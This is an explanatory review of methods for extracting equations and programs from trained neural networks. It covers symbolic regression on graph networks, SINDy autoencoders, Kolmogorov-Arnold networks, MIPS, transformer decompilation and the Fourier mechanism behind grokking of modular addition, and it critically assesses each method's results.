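This argument restricts the choice of coordinates much more than ordinary training does. The messages may still rotate, stretch or mix the force components, but they cannot distort them nonlinearly. If the number of neighbours is always the same, each message may also include a constant, because the node function can subtract the total. The formulas Cranmer and colleagues expected to find include such a constant.

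The remaining mixing matters little for these forces because it preserves their dependence on distance. A spring with a natural length of 1 exerts a force proportional to (1 − 1/r) times the displacement (Δx, Δy), where r is the distance. In the example above, the first message component would be (1 − 1/r)(2Δx + Δy), which has the same factor of (1 − 1/r) as each component of the force.

When a message has 100 numbers, the node function no longer has an inverse. The message can then contain quantities that the node function does not use or cancels out, so a component with a large variance need not be part of the force.

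### Which laws the search recovered

Cranmer and colleagues first checked how well a linear combination of the true force components could reproduce the largest message components. They then used symbolic regression to fit a formula to the single most important component. The table gives the R² of the linear fit, followed by whether the search recovered the law:

| Simulated force | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
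|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.016, no | 0.947, yes | 0.004, no | 0.185, no |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013, no | 0.980, yes | 0.002, no | 0.425, no |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000, no | 1.000, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.796, yes |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000, no | 1.000, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.332, yes |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004, no | 0.993, yes | 0.990, yes | 0.770, no |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002, no | 0.994, yes | 0.977, yes | 0.214, no |
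| Springs, 2D | 0.032, no | 1.000, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.883, yes |
| Springs, 3D | 0.036, no | 0.995, yes | 1.000, yes | 0.214, yes |

The bottleneck version gave the correct law in all eight cases, the L1 version in six, the KL version in four and the standard version in none. Yet the standard network predicted accelerations about as well as the bottleneck network, so the predictions alone could not show which network had readable messages. For two-dimensional springs, their errors on new simulations were 0.047 and 0.046 respectively.

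One successful formula, from the L1 network for two-dimensional springs, was (1 − 1/r)(0.60Δx + 1.36Δy), apart from rounding and a small constant. This is the form expected from the linearity argument. The search also recovered a force that switches off below a distance of 2, using an "if" operator that the researchers had included.

Some of the results depended on the details of the search. Cranmer and colleagues produced the table of successes with PySR, but they also used an older program, Eureqa. The table lists three-dimensional springs with the KL penalty as a success, but elsewhere the paper gives 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz as a failed reconstruction of the same case. That formula depends on distance only through the displacement. The researchers do not claim to know in general when the method will work.

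Choosing a formula by its score could also leave out part of a message. For the two-dimensional 1/r² law, one formula on the front was (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³, where m₂ is the sending particle's mass. Its mean absolute error was 18.4. A shorter formula, −142m₂Δy/r³, had an error of 160 but a slightly higher score (0.44 against 0.42). Here too, the symmetry of the force makes the omission less serious, because the Δy term alone shows how the force depends on mass and distance.

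Cranmer and colleagues also trained an energy-based version. It computes one number for each pair of particles and one for each particle, adds them to get the total energy, and derives the motion from the energy's derivatives. Since each pair contributes a single number, there are no components to mix. For charged particles, the search found a pair energy proportional to q₁q₂/r, plus terms that do not affect the motion. This is the correct potential for charged particles, whose law was the only one in the table that the L1 version missed.

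### Two small searches instead of one large one

Symbolic regression could not find these laws without the network. When Cranmer and colleagues gave Eureqa the raw properties of six particles under a 1/r² force, it returned a formula that fitted poorly and combined the coordinates of a few particles in a meaningless way.

Tan and colleagues explain the difference by counting candidates. Suppose the answer has the form a(Σ b), where b is a function of a pair of particles and a is applied to the sum. If each function has N candidate formulas, a joint search must check N² combinations. A trained graph network supplies the inputs and outputs of each function separately, so two independent searches must check only 2N formulas. If N is a billion, a computer that checks a million formulas per second needs 33 minutes for the separate searches and about 32,000 years for the joint one.

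This saving requires the network to divide the problem in the same way as the true law. The researchers arranged this by choosing an architecture that sums pairwise terms, but Eureqa was not given this structure in the failed run. The comparison therefore shows that the known structure and the network are very useful together, but not how well a direct search would do given the same structure.

### Repeating the experiment with pruning

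The bottleneck version requires the researcher to know how many components the force has. In SymTorch, Tan and colleagues tried to remove this requirement by starting with long messages and, during training, repeatedly switching off the components that vary least. They say this requires no prior knowledge of the system's dimension, but they describe pruning until the number of components matches that of the system, and they do not explain how to choose the stopping point for an unfamiliar system.

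They trained networks on four two-dimensional force laws (charges, springs, 1/r and 1/r²) and fitted formulas to two message components for each law. With pruning, all eight formulas had the correct form, although one contained a small extra constant and another left out Δy. The bottleneck networks also produced eight formulas with the correct form, the L1 networks six, and the KL and standard networks four each.

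The results without a bottleneck or pruning were less consistent with the earlier experiments. In 2020, the KL version gave the 1/r law but not the 1/r² law, and the reverse happened in 2026. The standard version failed every time in 2020 but produced some correct formulas in 2026. A single successful extraction from one of these networks is therefore weak evidence that the same training method will succeed again.

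Some of the successful formulas described accelerations rather than forces. For the 1/r and 1/r² laws, they left out the mass of the receiving particle. Gravity is proportional to that mass, so dividing by it to get the acceleration cancels it out. The message function can therefore compute accelerations directly, and the node function only has to pass on their sum. The network's predictions are the same either way, so a person has to recognise which quantity the formula describes.

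### The Lorenz system in arbitrary coordinates

Linear mixing causes more trouble when the variables obey different equations. With the constants that Tan and colleagues used, the Lorenz system is

$$\dot{x} = 10(y - x), \qquad \dot{y} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \dot{z} = xy - 2.7z$$

If we replace x with u = x + z and keep y and z, the first equation becomes

$$\dot{u} = -10u + 10y + 7.3z + uy - yz$$

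It now has five terms instead of two, and the whole system has 13 instead of seven. The motion is the same, but the equations are much harder to recognise.

Tan and colleagues simulated one long Lorenz trajectory and converted its three variables into ten observed channels, each a random linear mixture of the three. Their network had a linear encoder that reduced the ten channels to three hidden variables, a small nonlinear network that predicted how fast these variables change, and a decoder that reversed the encoder. PySR then fitted formulas to the nonlinear part. With the hidden variables written as h₁, h₂ and h₃, the second equation was

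$$\dot{h}_2 = h_1(-0.34h_2 - 4.46) - (h_2 + 0.53)(0.01h_3^2 - 16.31) + 8.72h_3$$

This equation does not look like any of the Lorenz equations, partly because the encoder's coordinates were arbitrary. That cannot be the only reason, because a linear change of coordinates can only turn the Lorenz equations into other equations with products of at most two variables, and this one contains a term in h₂h₃². Tan and colleagues also say that the network had learned the dynamics only approximately.

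On the second half of the original trajectory, the mean squared error was 8.2 for the network and 15.7 for the formulas. The variance of the data was about 8,600, so both had an R² above 0.998. But on 200 new trajectories with random starting points, the formulas had a substantially lower average error than the network, and they traced the two lobes of the Lorenz attractor after the researchers converted the coordinates back. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted to the single trajectory they trained it on. Like the dark matter formula, these formulas did not describe the network exactly, even though they made better predictions.

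### Learning coordinates and equations together

Unlike the encoder in the previous experiment, the SINDy autoencoder from *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* is trained to produce coordinates with short equations. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input x into a shorter list of numbers z, then reconstructs x from z. In the SINDy autoencoder, z must also obey an equation built from a library of candidate terms, as in ordinary SINDy.

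With E for the encoder and D for the decoder, the loss is

$$\|x - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda_1\|\dot{x} - \nabla D(z)\,\Theta(z)\Xi\|^2 + \lambda_2\|\nabla E(x)\,\dot{x} - \Theta(z)\Xi\|^2 + \lambda_3\|\Xi\|_1$$

The first term measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs its input. In the second and third terms, Θ(z)Ξ is the rate of change of z predicted by the library and its coefficients. The second term converts this rate into a rate of change for the original data and compares it with the measured one. The third compares Θ(z)Ξ with the actual rate of change of z, calculated from the measured data using the chain rule. The last term penalises large coefficients. The method also sets small coefficients to zero, as the original algorithm does.

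All of these terms affect the encoder, so training can change its coordinates to make the equations sparser. In the example above, training would favor the version of the Lorenz system with seven terms over the one with 13. The method was tested on high-dimensional data generated from the Lorenz system, spiral waves in a reaction-diffusion system, and a pendulum.

The user has to choose the number of hidden variables and the library before training, and also needs the measurements' rates of change. Sparsity selects coordinates in which the equation is short when written with the library's terms, so a different library could lead to different coordinates. SymTorch's Lorenz experiment used a more flexible search, PySR, which did not need a library of terms. Its encoder was more restricted: it was linear, which suited the data only because the researchers had mixed the variables linearly.

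Later versions of the method are designed to be more robust. *Bayesian autoencoders for data-driven discovery of coordinates, governing equations and fundamental constants* (2022) combines the method with Bayesian sparse regression, which has helped SINDy handle noisy and limited data. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) adds a component that removes noise from the observations while the network learns the coordinates and equations.

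### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

Another approach is to make every part of the network simple enough to read. In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), each connection carries its own learned function of one variable, and each node adds up the results:

$$y_j = \sum_i \phi_{ji}(x_i)$$

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) are named after a theorem that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded, closed region can be built from additions and continuous functions of one variable. KANs usually store each one-variable function as a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. After training, a program compares each curve with a library of functions such as a·sin(bx + c) + d and replaces the curve with the function that fits best. Combining the replacements gives a formula for the whole network.

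A KAN can multiply x and y by computing x + y at one node and x² + y² at another. The next layer squares the first result, subtracts the second and halves the difference, which gives xy. If both inputs are positive, a KAN can instead add their logarithms and take the exponential of the sum. Every curve in both networks has a simple formula, but the networks use different steps. A KAN's readable curves therefore don't remove the uncertainty about internal coordinates. Some newer versions include multiplication nodes, which make products easier to represent.

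Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) have recovered exact formulas in small problems with a suitable library of candidate functions. *Deep Legendre Transform* (2025) used them to find the Legendre transforms of three functions of two variables. The Legendre transform, which is common in mechanics, converts one function into another. The expressions were correct up to rounding, but the library contained only polynomials up to third order, exponentials and logarithms.

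*Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics* (2026) reports success on all six of its test systems, which included z² + c, eᶻ + c and sin(z) + c. Success here means that the most important curves belonged to the right family, such as polynomial or exponential, which is a weaker result than recovering the whole equation. The R² of the fits ranged from 0.905 to 0.989, and 0.905 is a loose fit for a noiseless curve of one variable.

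The extraction step is often unreliable. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ten formulas from a physics benchmark with a library of 25 functions. Over a limited range, several functions can fit the same curve almost equally well, so a small change in training can change which one the program selects. A function that fits its curve well may also cause a large error later in the network. For one formula, the test error averaged about 1,310 over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 2,210.

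Their solution is to test each replacement inside the network. The program temporarily inserts a candidate function, trains the whole network for 100 steps and measures the error of the network's final output. After trying all the candidates, it keeps the best one and moves on to the next connection. With their library, this takes 2,500 training steps per connection. On the formula above, it reduced the average error to 0.74.

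The experiments also varied network size and other training settings. The best alternative to the standard method reduced the median error by 13.6% to 99.8%, depending on the formula. Testing replacements inside the network gave the lowest median error on seven of the ten formulas. On the other three, the best method still fitted each curve separately but used a different type of curve. Lower error makes a formula more useful, but these figures do not measure how often the method recovered the true formula.

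In *KAN-SR*, Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez (2025) measured how often their program recovered the exact equation in a physics benchmark. It recovered 93.3% of the easy equations, 60% of the medium ones and 12% of the hard ones, compared with 60%, 30% and 4% for PySR. With added noise equal to 10% of the signal's typical size, the program's rates fell to 53.3%, 25% and 4%. KANs account for only part of the improvement over PySR, because the program first searches simple expressions exhaustively, then looks for symmetries and ways to divide the problem before it trains a KAN. The benchmark tests used only single-layer KANs. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez say that larger and deeper KANs spread the calculation out and make formulas harder to extract.

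They also tested the program on a simulated fermentation in which biomass X grows by consuming a substrate S. The true growth law and the formula they found were

$$\frac{30.87\,XS}{(X + 121.87)(S + 105.4)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.25\,XS}{S + 103.51}$$

The formula leaves out the factor X + 121.87, which represents biomass inhibiting its own growth, but its predictions were still close to the test data, probably because X stays small. With at most 90 units of substrate and a yield of 0.07, X cannot rise above about 7, so the missing factor changes by less than 6%. Dividing 30.87 by 121.87 gives 0.25, the coefficient in the formula. Even a perfect search might select the shorter law, and only experiments with much more biomass would reveal the difference.

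### Networks that receive the governing equation

Tan and colleagues' networks trained on ten data points had the most prior knowledge built in. They were physics-informed neural networks, whose training loss includes a penalty for violating a given differential equation. The researchers supplied the equations for heat flow, a travelling wave and a damped oscillator, then fitted formulas to 5,000 outputs from each trained network.

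For heat flow, PySR returned sin(3.144x)·exp(−1.981t), while the exact solution is sin(πx)·exp(−1.974t). The result for the wave was equally close. For the oscillator, PySR found the correct damping rate, but its frequency was about 1.4% too low and it missed a small phase shift.

These formulas solve equations that the researchers had supplied, so the experiment did not discover a law. It did recover two unknown constants that the networks had to learn. The heat formula gave a diffusivity of 0.201 (true value 0.200), and the wave formula gave a wave speed of 0.670 (true value 0.670). For the oscillator, the researchers supplied the constants as well. The method could help a scientist who knows the governing equation but has few measurements and no closed-form solution.

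### What the experimenters supplied

| Design | Variables | Operators or library | Number of hidden variables | Other structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph networks, Cranmer and colleagues | Masses, charges, displacements, distance | Arithmetic, powers, exponentials, logarithms, comparisons, "if" | Preset in the bottleneck version; encouraged to be small in the L1 and KL versions | Pairwise messages, added together |
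| Pruned graph networks, Tan and colleagues | The same | +, −, ×, 1/x, exponentials, logarithms | Reduced during training to match the system | The same |
| Lorenz network, Tan and colleagues | Ten channels and their rates of change | +, −, × | Three | Linear encoder and decoder |
| SINDy autoencoder | Measurements and their rates of change | Fixed library of terms | Preset | Nonlinear encoder and decoder, sparse equation |
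| KANs, Sovrano and colleagues | The named inputs of each formula | 25 functions of one variable | Several widths tested | One hidden layer, with two multiplication nodes |
| Physics-informed networks, Tan and colleagues | Position and time, or time alone | 1/x, sines, exponentials, and cosines where needed | Not applicable | Governing equation in the loss |

In the graph network experiments, the researchers supplied several symmetries of the force laws but not the laws themselves. The search still had to find the exponent of the distance, the role of each mass and charge, and how these combine. Adding up the messages made the order of the neighbours irrelevant. Replacing positions with displacements made the location of the whole system irrelevant, and Cranmer and colleagues also shifted all the particles by random amounts during training. Including the distance r as a variable gave the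 search a quantity that stays the same when the system rotates. Without knowing that these symmetries applied, the researchers would have had to search for formulas in the original coordinates of both particles, where even the distance in two dimensions is √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²).

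## Experiments on networks trained to run known algorithms

A law of motion extracted from a network usually has slightly inaccurate coefficients, so someone has to judge whether it is close enough. Algorithms on whole numbers allow a stricter test, because a program for adding two numbers is either right for every input or wrong for some. They also make coordinates easier to choose, because if a network only has to remember a few bits or integers, its activations may fall into separate clusters whose positions give clues about which numbers they represent.

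Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, used this idea in MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which trains a network on examples of a task and then converts it into Python code automatically. The networks are recurrent, which means that they read a list one item at a time and carry information forward in a hidden state, a short list of activations. At step i, the network computes

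$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

where x is the input, h is the hidden state and y is the output. Both f and g are small ordinary networks, and MIPS looks for a formula for each.

### Searching for the smallest network

MIPS trains its own networks instead of starting from one already trained, and looks for the smallest that performs the task perfectly, so that there is less to explain. Five numbers describe a network's size: the number of hidden units, and the width and depth of f and g. Within the limits that Michaud and colleagues set, there are about 75 million combinations. MIPS ranks them by depth first, then by the number of hidden units, then by width.

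MIPS moves up the ranking in increasingly large steps, training five networks with different random seeds at each size it tries. When one of them correctly answers all 65,536 examples in a test batch, it searches back down for a smaller size that also works.

The sizes of the networks were sometimes informative. The smallest network that output the number from k steps earlier had k + 1 hidden units, one for each number it had to store.

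### Normalising the weights

Training leaves the hidden state in arbitrary coordinates, as it does in any linear layer. If f is linear, it has the form Wh + Vx + b, where W and V are matrices of weights and b is a list of constants. Changing the coordinates from h to Ah, for any invertible matrix A, turns these into

$$W' = AWA^{-1}, \qquad V' = AV, \qquad b' = Ab$$

MIPS uses this freedom to put the weights into a standard form.

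MIPS first "whitens" the hidden state, rescaling it so that its components are uncorrelated and equally large. This only makes the next calculation more stable. MIPS then converts W to Jordan normal form. Apart from small blocks that represent rotations, the only off-diagonal entries in this form are some 1s just above the diagonal. If W can be made diagonal, each hidden variable changes independently. W cannot be made diagonal in a network that stores the last few numbers, because the network has to pass each number along a chain of variables. In Jordan form, each variable in the chain copies its neighbour.

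Some transformations, described by Toeplitz matrices, leave this form of W unchanged. MIPS uses them to simplify V, so that the input enters the calculation in fewer places. De-biasing then moves constants from f into g if they affect only the current output. Finally, MIPS rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number. Unlike the earlier steps, which are changes of coordinates, rounding can slightly change what the network computes.

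The effect is clear in the programs for adding up the last five numbers. Without normalisation, one of the five variables had the update rule b − c − d − e + x + 480, and the output was 483 − d. With normalisation, the rules were

$$a \leftarrow x, \quad b \leftarrow a, \quad c \leftarrow b, \quad d \leftarrow c, \quad e \leftarrow d$$

and the output was a + b + c + d + e. (All the rules use the values from the previous step.) Both programs give the right answer, but it takes several lines of algebra to see why the first one does.

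The Jordan form is very sensitive to small errors. Consider the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ \delta & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

W is already in Jordan form if δ is exactly zero, but if δ is 0.01, the Jordan form is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.1 and −0.1, and the link between the two variables disappears. Training rarely produces an exact zero, so MIPS needs a tolerance. Michaud and colleagues set it at 0.7, which is very loose unless the ideal weights are whole numbers.

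### Decoding the hidden states

MIPS next runs the network on the training data and groups the hidden states into clusters. If the number of clusters is a power of two, they may represent bits. For binary addition, about 10,000 hidden states formed four clusters, enough for two bits. The clusters' positions do not always show which cluster stands for which pair of bits, so MIPS tries every assignment and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Four clusters have 24 possible assignments and eight have 40,320, but 16 have about 21 trillion, so this search is practical only up to about three bits.

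Integers appear instead as points on a regular grid, or lattice. Michaud and colleagues give the example of a single hidden unit with the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbouring values are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5. The largest number that divides all of them is 1.5, so this is the spacing of the lattice. Subtracting 0.2 from each value and dividing by 1.5 gives 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the unit encodes an integer k as

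$$h = 1.5k + 0.2$$

The value for k = 3 is missing because it did not occur in the data, but the method still works. An offset of 1.7 with the integers 0, 1, 3 and 4 would be equally valid.

With several hidden units, MIPS applies the same idea to the areas or volumes of the lattice's cells. It tolerates some noise by ignoring small remainders, and it chooses the tolerance that gives the most compact description of the data. The labels are still not unique, because the pairs (p, q) and (p + q, q) describe the same two-dimensional grid. MIPS prefers short steps between grid points, but this does not always give the most natural variables. Its program for the sum of the last two numbers is

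$$a \leftarrow x + 99 - b, \qquad b \leftarrow 99 - x$$

with a as the output. It stores the sum itself and 99 minus the latest number, where a person would probably have stored the last two numbers.

### From lookup tables to code

Once each hidden state is a set of bits or integers, f and g become lookup tables, and MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces each table.

MIPS can always write a formula for a table of bits by joining every combination of inputs that gives 1 with "or". If the order of the inputs makes no difference, it also writes a formula based on how many of them are 1, and returns the shorter of the two. For a table of integers, it first tries a linear formula with whole-number coefficients. If that fails, it uses the exhaustive search from an earlier program, AI Feynman, to try every expression of up to six symbols. The operations include addition, subtraction,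 multiplication, remainders and absolute values. The search accepts only a formula that matches all 100 data points it checks, so it produces no Pareto front.

For binary addition, MIPS found that one bit of the hidden state was the output digit a and the other was the carry b. If c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, the program is

$$a \leftarrow b \oplus c \oplus d, \qquad b \leftarrow [\,b + c + d > 1\,]$$

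The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", so a is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1. The bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. This is the ripple-carry adder, the binary version of adding in columns by hand. The digits arrive in reverse order, starting with the ones column, so 3 is 1, 1, 0, 0 and 6 is 0, 1, 1, 0. The program adds them as follows:

| Step | c | d | Carry in | Output digit | Carry out |
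|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the usual order, the output is 1001, which is 9.

### Which tasks MIPS solved

MIPS produced a fully accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so this figure measures how often they could extract an algorithm from a network that had learned one, not how often the whole process, including training, would work on a new problem.

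In the journal version of the paper, Michaud and colleagues also list the type of formula that each task requires, and the success rate depends heavily on it:

| Type of formula | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 | 17 |
| Boolean | 15 | 10 |
| Integer, found by symbolic search | 27 | 5 |
| Outside the method's scope | 2 | 0 |

Many of the linear tasks were close variants of one another, such as the sums of the last two, last three, and up to the last seven numbers. The symbolic search found only five programs: the difference between the last two numbers (itself a linear function), the absolute value of that difference, whether the two numbers were equal, the absolute value of the current number, and a running sum modulo 3. Most of the successes therefore came from tasks where linear regression or a table of bits was enough once MIPS had decoded the hidden state.

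MIPS solved addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 through 8. The smallest network for modulo 3 had one hidden unit, and the smallest for modulo 8 had 67. Michaud and colleagues do not explain these failures or say whether the networks used trigonometric solutions like those found in other networks.

The MIPS paper describes two main ways in which the method fails. One is noise or nonlinearity in the hidden states, which can make the decoder assign the wrong integer to a few of them. This happened when the task was to compute the absolute value of the current number minus that of the previous one. A person could still recognise the formula in the faulty lookup table, but a search that requires an exact match rejects the formula. PySR would tolerate a few errors, though it might then return a formula that was only approximately right.

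MIPS also has trouble with continuous computation. It assumes that the network switches between a limited number of distinct states, but a network can also store information in a quantity that varies smoothly. According to Michaud and colleagues, this is why MIPS failed on tasks where the network had to output the most frequent number so far.

The researchers also gave GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, two example lists from each task and three attempts to write a program. It solved 30 tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that it did not. This test was in January 2024, so it doesn't show how current language models would do. The researchers pointed out that their benchmark could not show MIPS to be better than a language model, only that the two could complement each other.

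### Proving that a program is correct

Michaud and colleagues ultimately want to turn networks into formally verifiable programs. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification for every permitted input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tries. Such proofs might be possible for short programs, even though networks seem too messy for them. Michaud and colleagues connect this aim with the provably safe AI systems that Tegmark and Omohundro advocated in *Provably safe systems* (2023).

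They tried this with the adder, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. They converted the Python code to Dafny and wrote a specification by hand, requiring the output to equal Dafny's own sum of the two numbers. They also had to add loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time the program repeats its main loop. One invariant is that the carry is 1 if both digits in the previous column were 1, or if only one was 1 and the output digit there was 0. With these invariants, Dafny completed the proof automatically.

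Michaud and colleagues say this proves that the program can add any binary numbers, but their Dafny code covers only pairs of ten-digit binary numbers. There are about a million such pairs, so a computer could have tested them all. A proof would be needed to cover numbers of every length, because no computer could test them all.

The proof also applies only to the program, not to the network. To benefit from it, a user would have to run the program instead, or separately prove that the two always agree. The proof requires a specification, which is easy to write for addition, but nobody knows how to write one for many of the tasks people give to neural networks, such as translation.

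### A transformer designed for extraction

Michaud and colleagues suggested extending MIPS to transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single symbols. Attention heads move information between positions in the sequence, and small ordinary networks called MLPs process the information at each position. In a standard transformer, every component adds its results to the same list of numbers, which mixes different quantities.

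Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, avoid this with a new architecture, the Discrete Transformer. Each component stores its result as a separate number, and each MLP normally reads only two numbers. At first, a component can take a weighted average of many inputs, but training gradually narrows this to a single input. Each attention head ends up copying one number from one position to another.

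After training, PySR fits a formula to each MLP. Separate code checks whether each attention head copies from a fixed number of steps back or picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. Substituting these results into one another, starting from the output, gives a program for the whole network.

The extracted programs were 100% accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. The exceptions were binary addition (99%), balanced parentheses (98%), division by 3 (67%) and motion in a magnetic field (2%). The method also produced programs with small errors for five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average and a damped oscillator, which MIPS cannot handle. Zhang and colleagues say the method performs comparably to MIPS on the tasks the two share. However, they left out tasks whose rules PySR's default operators cannot express, and credit MIPS with solving two tasks,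 the maximum and minimum of the last two numbers, that are not in its published list.

In one task, the network had to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits was 1. PySR's formula for the MLP was

$$v = 3.57(x_{t-1} - 0.41)(x_t - 0.41) - 0.61$$

This does not look like a rule about bits. But the output layer multiplies v by −0.56 and adds small multiples of the two inputs, and the whole expression then simplifies, after rounding, to

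$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$$

which is exactly right: two 1s give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. A component can therefore have a short formula that makes sense only together with the rest of the network.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that the program depends on the architecture. For the larger of the last two numbers, the network normally used an MLP to compute the answer from the difference between them. When the researchers removed the MLPs, an attention head learned to pick the larger number directly. In a simulation of a spring, the network usually learned

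$$y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$$

but when they hid the two most recent outputs, it learned

$$y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$$

Applying the first equation twice gives the second. Both describe the same motion, so an extracted program may reflect the designer's choices as much as the data.

### Programs from ordinary transformers

RASP is a programming language whose basic operations correspond to those of a transformer. Researchers can compile RASP programs into transformer weights (*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, 2026). Others had already recovered programs from transformers made this way, but the weights of these transformers mirror the original code by design. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues instead worked with small transformers that had a standard architecture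 and normal training.

Huang and colleagues extract a program from a transformer without using symbolic regression. They first translate the whole transformer into a version of RASP. The translation is exact if a linear function can replace each step that rescales the activations, which was nearly true for many of their networks. But the program has to follow every path through the network, so its length grows exponentially with depth. They then delete every part that has little effect on the output and try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple operations from a library, such as "find the same token" or "look one position back".

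The result counts as a success if the program's predictions match the network's at every relevant position on at least 90% of inputs. This test compares the program with the network more directly than the MIPS experiments do, but a program that passes could still differ from the network on up to one input in ten.

One task was to find the most frequent character in a string. The initial translation was 56 lines for a network with one layer and about 16 million lines for a network with four. The method reduced both to the same kind of three-line program, which computes how often each character occurs and chooses the most frequent. MIPS failed on similar tasks because it needed separate states, whereas this version of RASP allows variables to take any value. For copying a string without repeated characters, the method recovered an algorithm that researchers had already proposed, which finds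 the earlier copy of the current character and outputs the character that followed it.

The extraction sometimes required manual work. In the program for sorting numbers, one function matched nothing in the library, so the researchers worked out what it did by looking at sample inputs and outputs.

Success depended strongly on whether a network could handle longer inputs than it had seen in training. Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150:

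| Type of task | Handled longer inputs | Of these, extracted | Did not handle longer inputs | Of these, extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

(A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules, such as all strings of correctly nested brackets.) Huang and colleagues argue that the networks in the fourth column probably contain no short program to extract. This is plausible, since a network that relies on tricks specific to short inputs would probably fail on long ones. But the method also failed on five networks that did handle longer inputs, so failure alone is not good evidence that a network lacks a short program. The researchers acknowledge that the method can miss one, for example when the rescaling steps are not close to linear.

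### Programs for parts of language models

Each of these networks learned a single task with a known solution. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, extracted programs from general-purpose language models, but only for their attention heads, and without symbolic regression. They recorded how strongly each head linked each token to the others in a set of children's stories. They asked another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to write a Python function that predicted the strength of these links from the text alone. The final library held 1,664 programs, one for every head in four models, and cost about $150 to produce.

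Hayes and colleagues scored each program by comparing its weights with the real ones, adding up the smaller of each pair and dividing by the sum of the larger. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the program predicts 1 and 0, the score is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. Using the best program in the library for each head, they report average scores of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, although their appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. The best program was almost never the one written for that head, and in TinyLlama a program written for a different head scored higher in 99.9% of cases. The library therefore worked more as a catalogue of common patterns than as a set of explanations of individual heads.

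Hayes and colleagues also ran a substitution test, in which they replaced attention heads with programs, starting with the highest-scoring heads. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. Programs from the wrong category raised it far more. Deleting the heads is a more demanding control, because many of the heads that are easiest to imitate attend mainly to the first token and contribute little. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs raised perplexity less than deletion did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the programs did no better than deletion until about a quarter of the heads had been removed, so for those heads the test cannot distinguish a correct program from no program.

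## Networks trained on group operations, where the symmetry is known

MIPS extracted a program for a running sum modulo 3 but failed on every modulus from 4 to 8. Other researchers have worked out by hand how small networks add with much larger moduli and combine permutations. Mathematicians already understood both tasks thoroughly, so the researchers had a good idea of which patterns to look for.

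### Clock arithmetic as a group

Addition modulo p works like a clock with p hours. You add two numbers from 0 to p − 1 and subtract p if the total is p or more. Modulo 5, for example, 2 + 4 = 1. The numbers and this operation form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a member of the same set. The rule must be associative, meaning that (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). One member, here 0, must leave the others unchanged, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. Modulo 5, the inverse of 2 is 3, because 2 + 3 = 0.

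The task is symmetric in that moving a forward by one hour also moves the answer forward by one hour, whatever b is. Waves express this symmetry as a rotation. If the numbers are equally spaced around a circle, with an angle w between neighbours, then a has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and adding 1 to a rotates the point by w. Fourier analysis, which writes a function as a sum of waves, is therefore a natural way to study a network trained on this task, provided the researcher knows that the task is addition on a circle.

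### Adding with sines and cosines

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Each number was a separate token, and nothing in the input showed the numbers' order or size. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these, but it answered the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

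According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network first converts each number into the sine and cosine of an angle. Its attention heads and MLP then combine them using the angle-addition formulas:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

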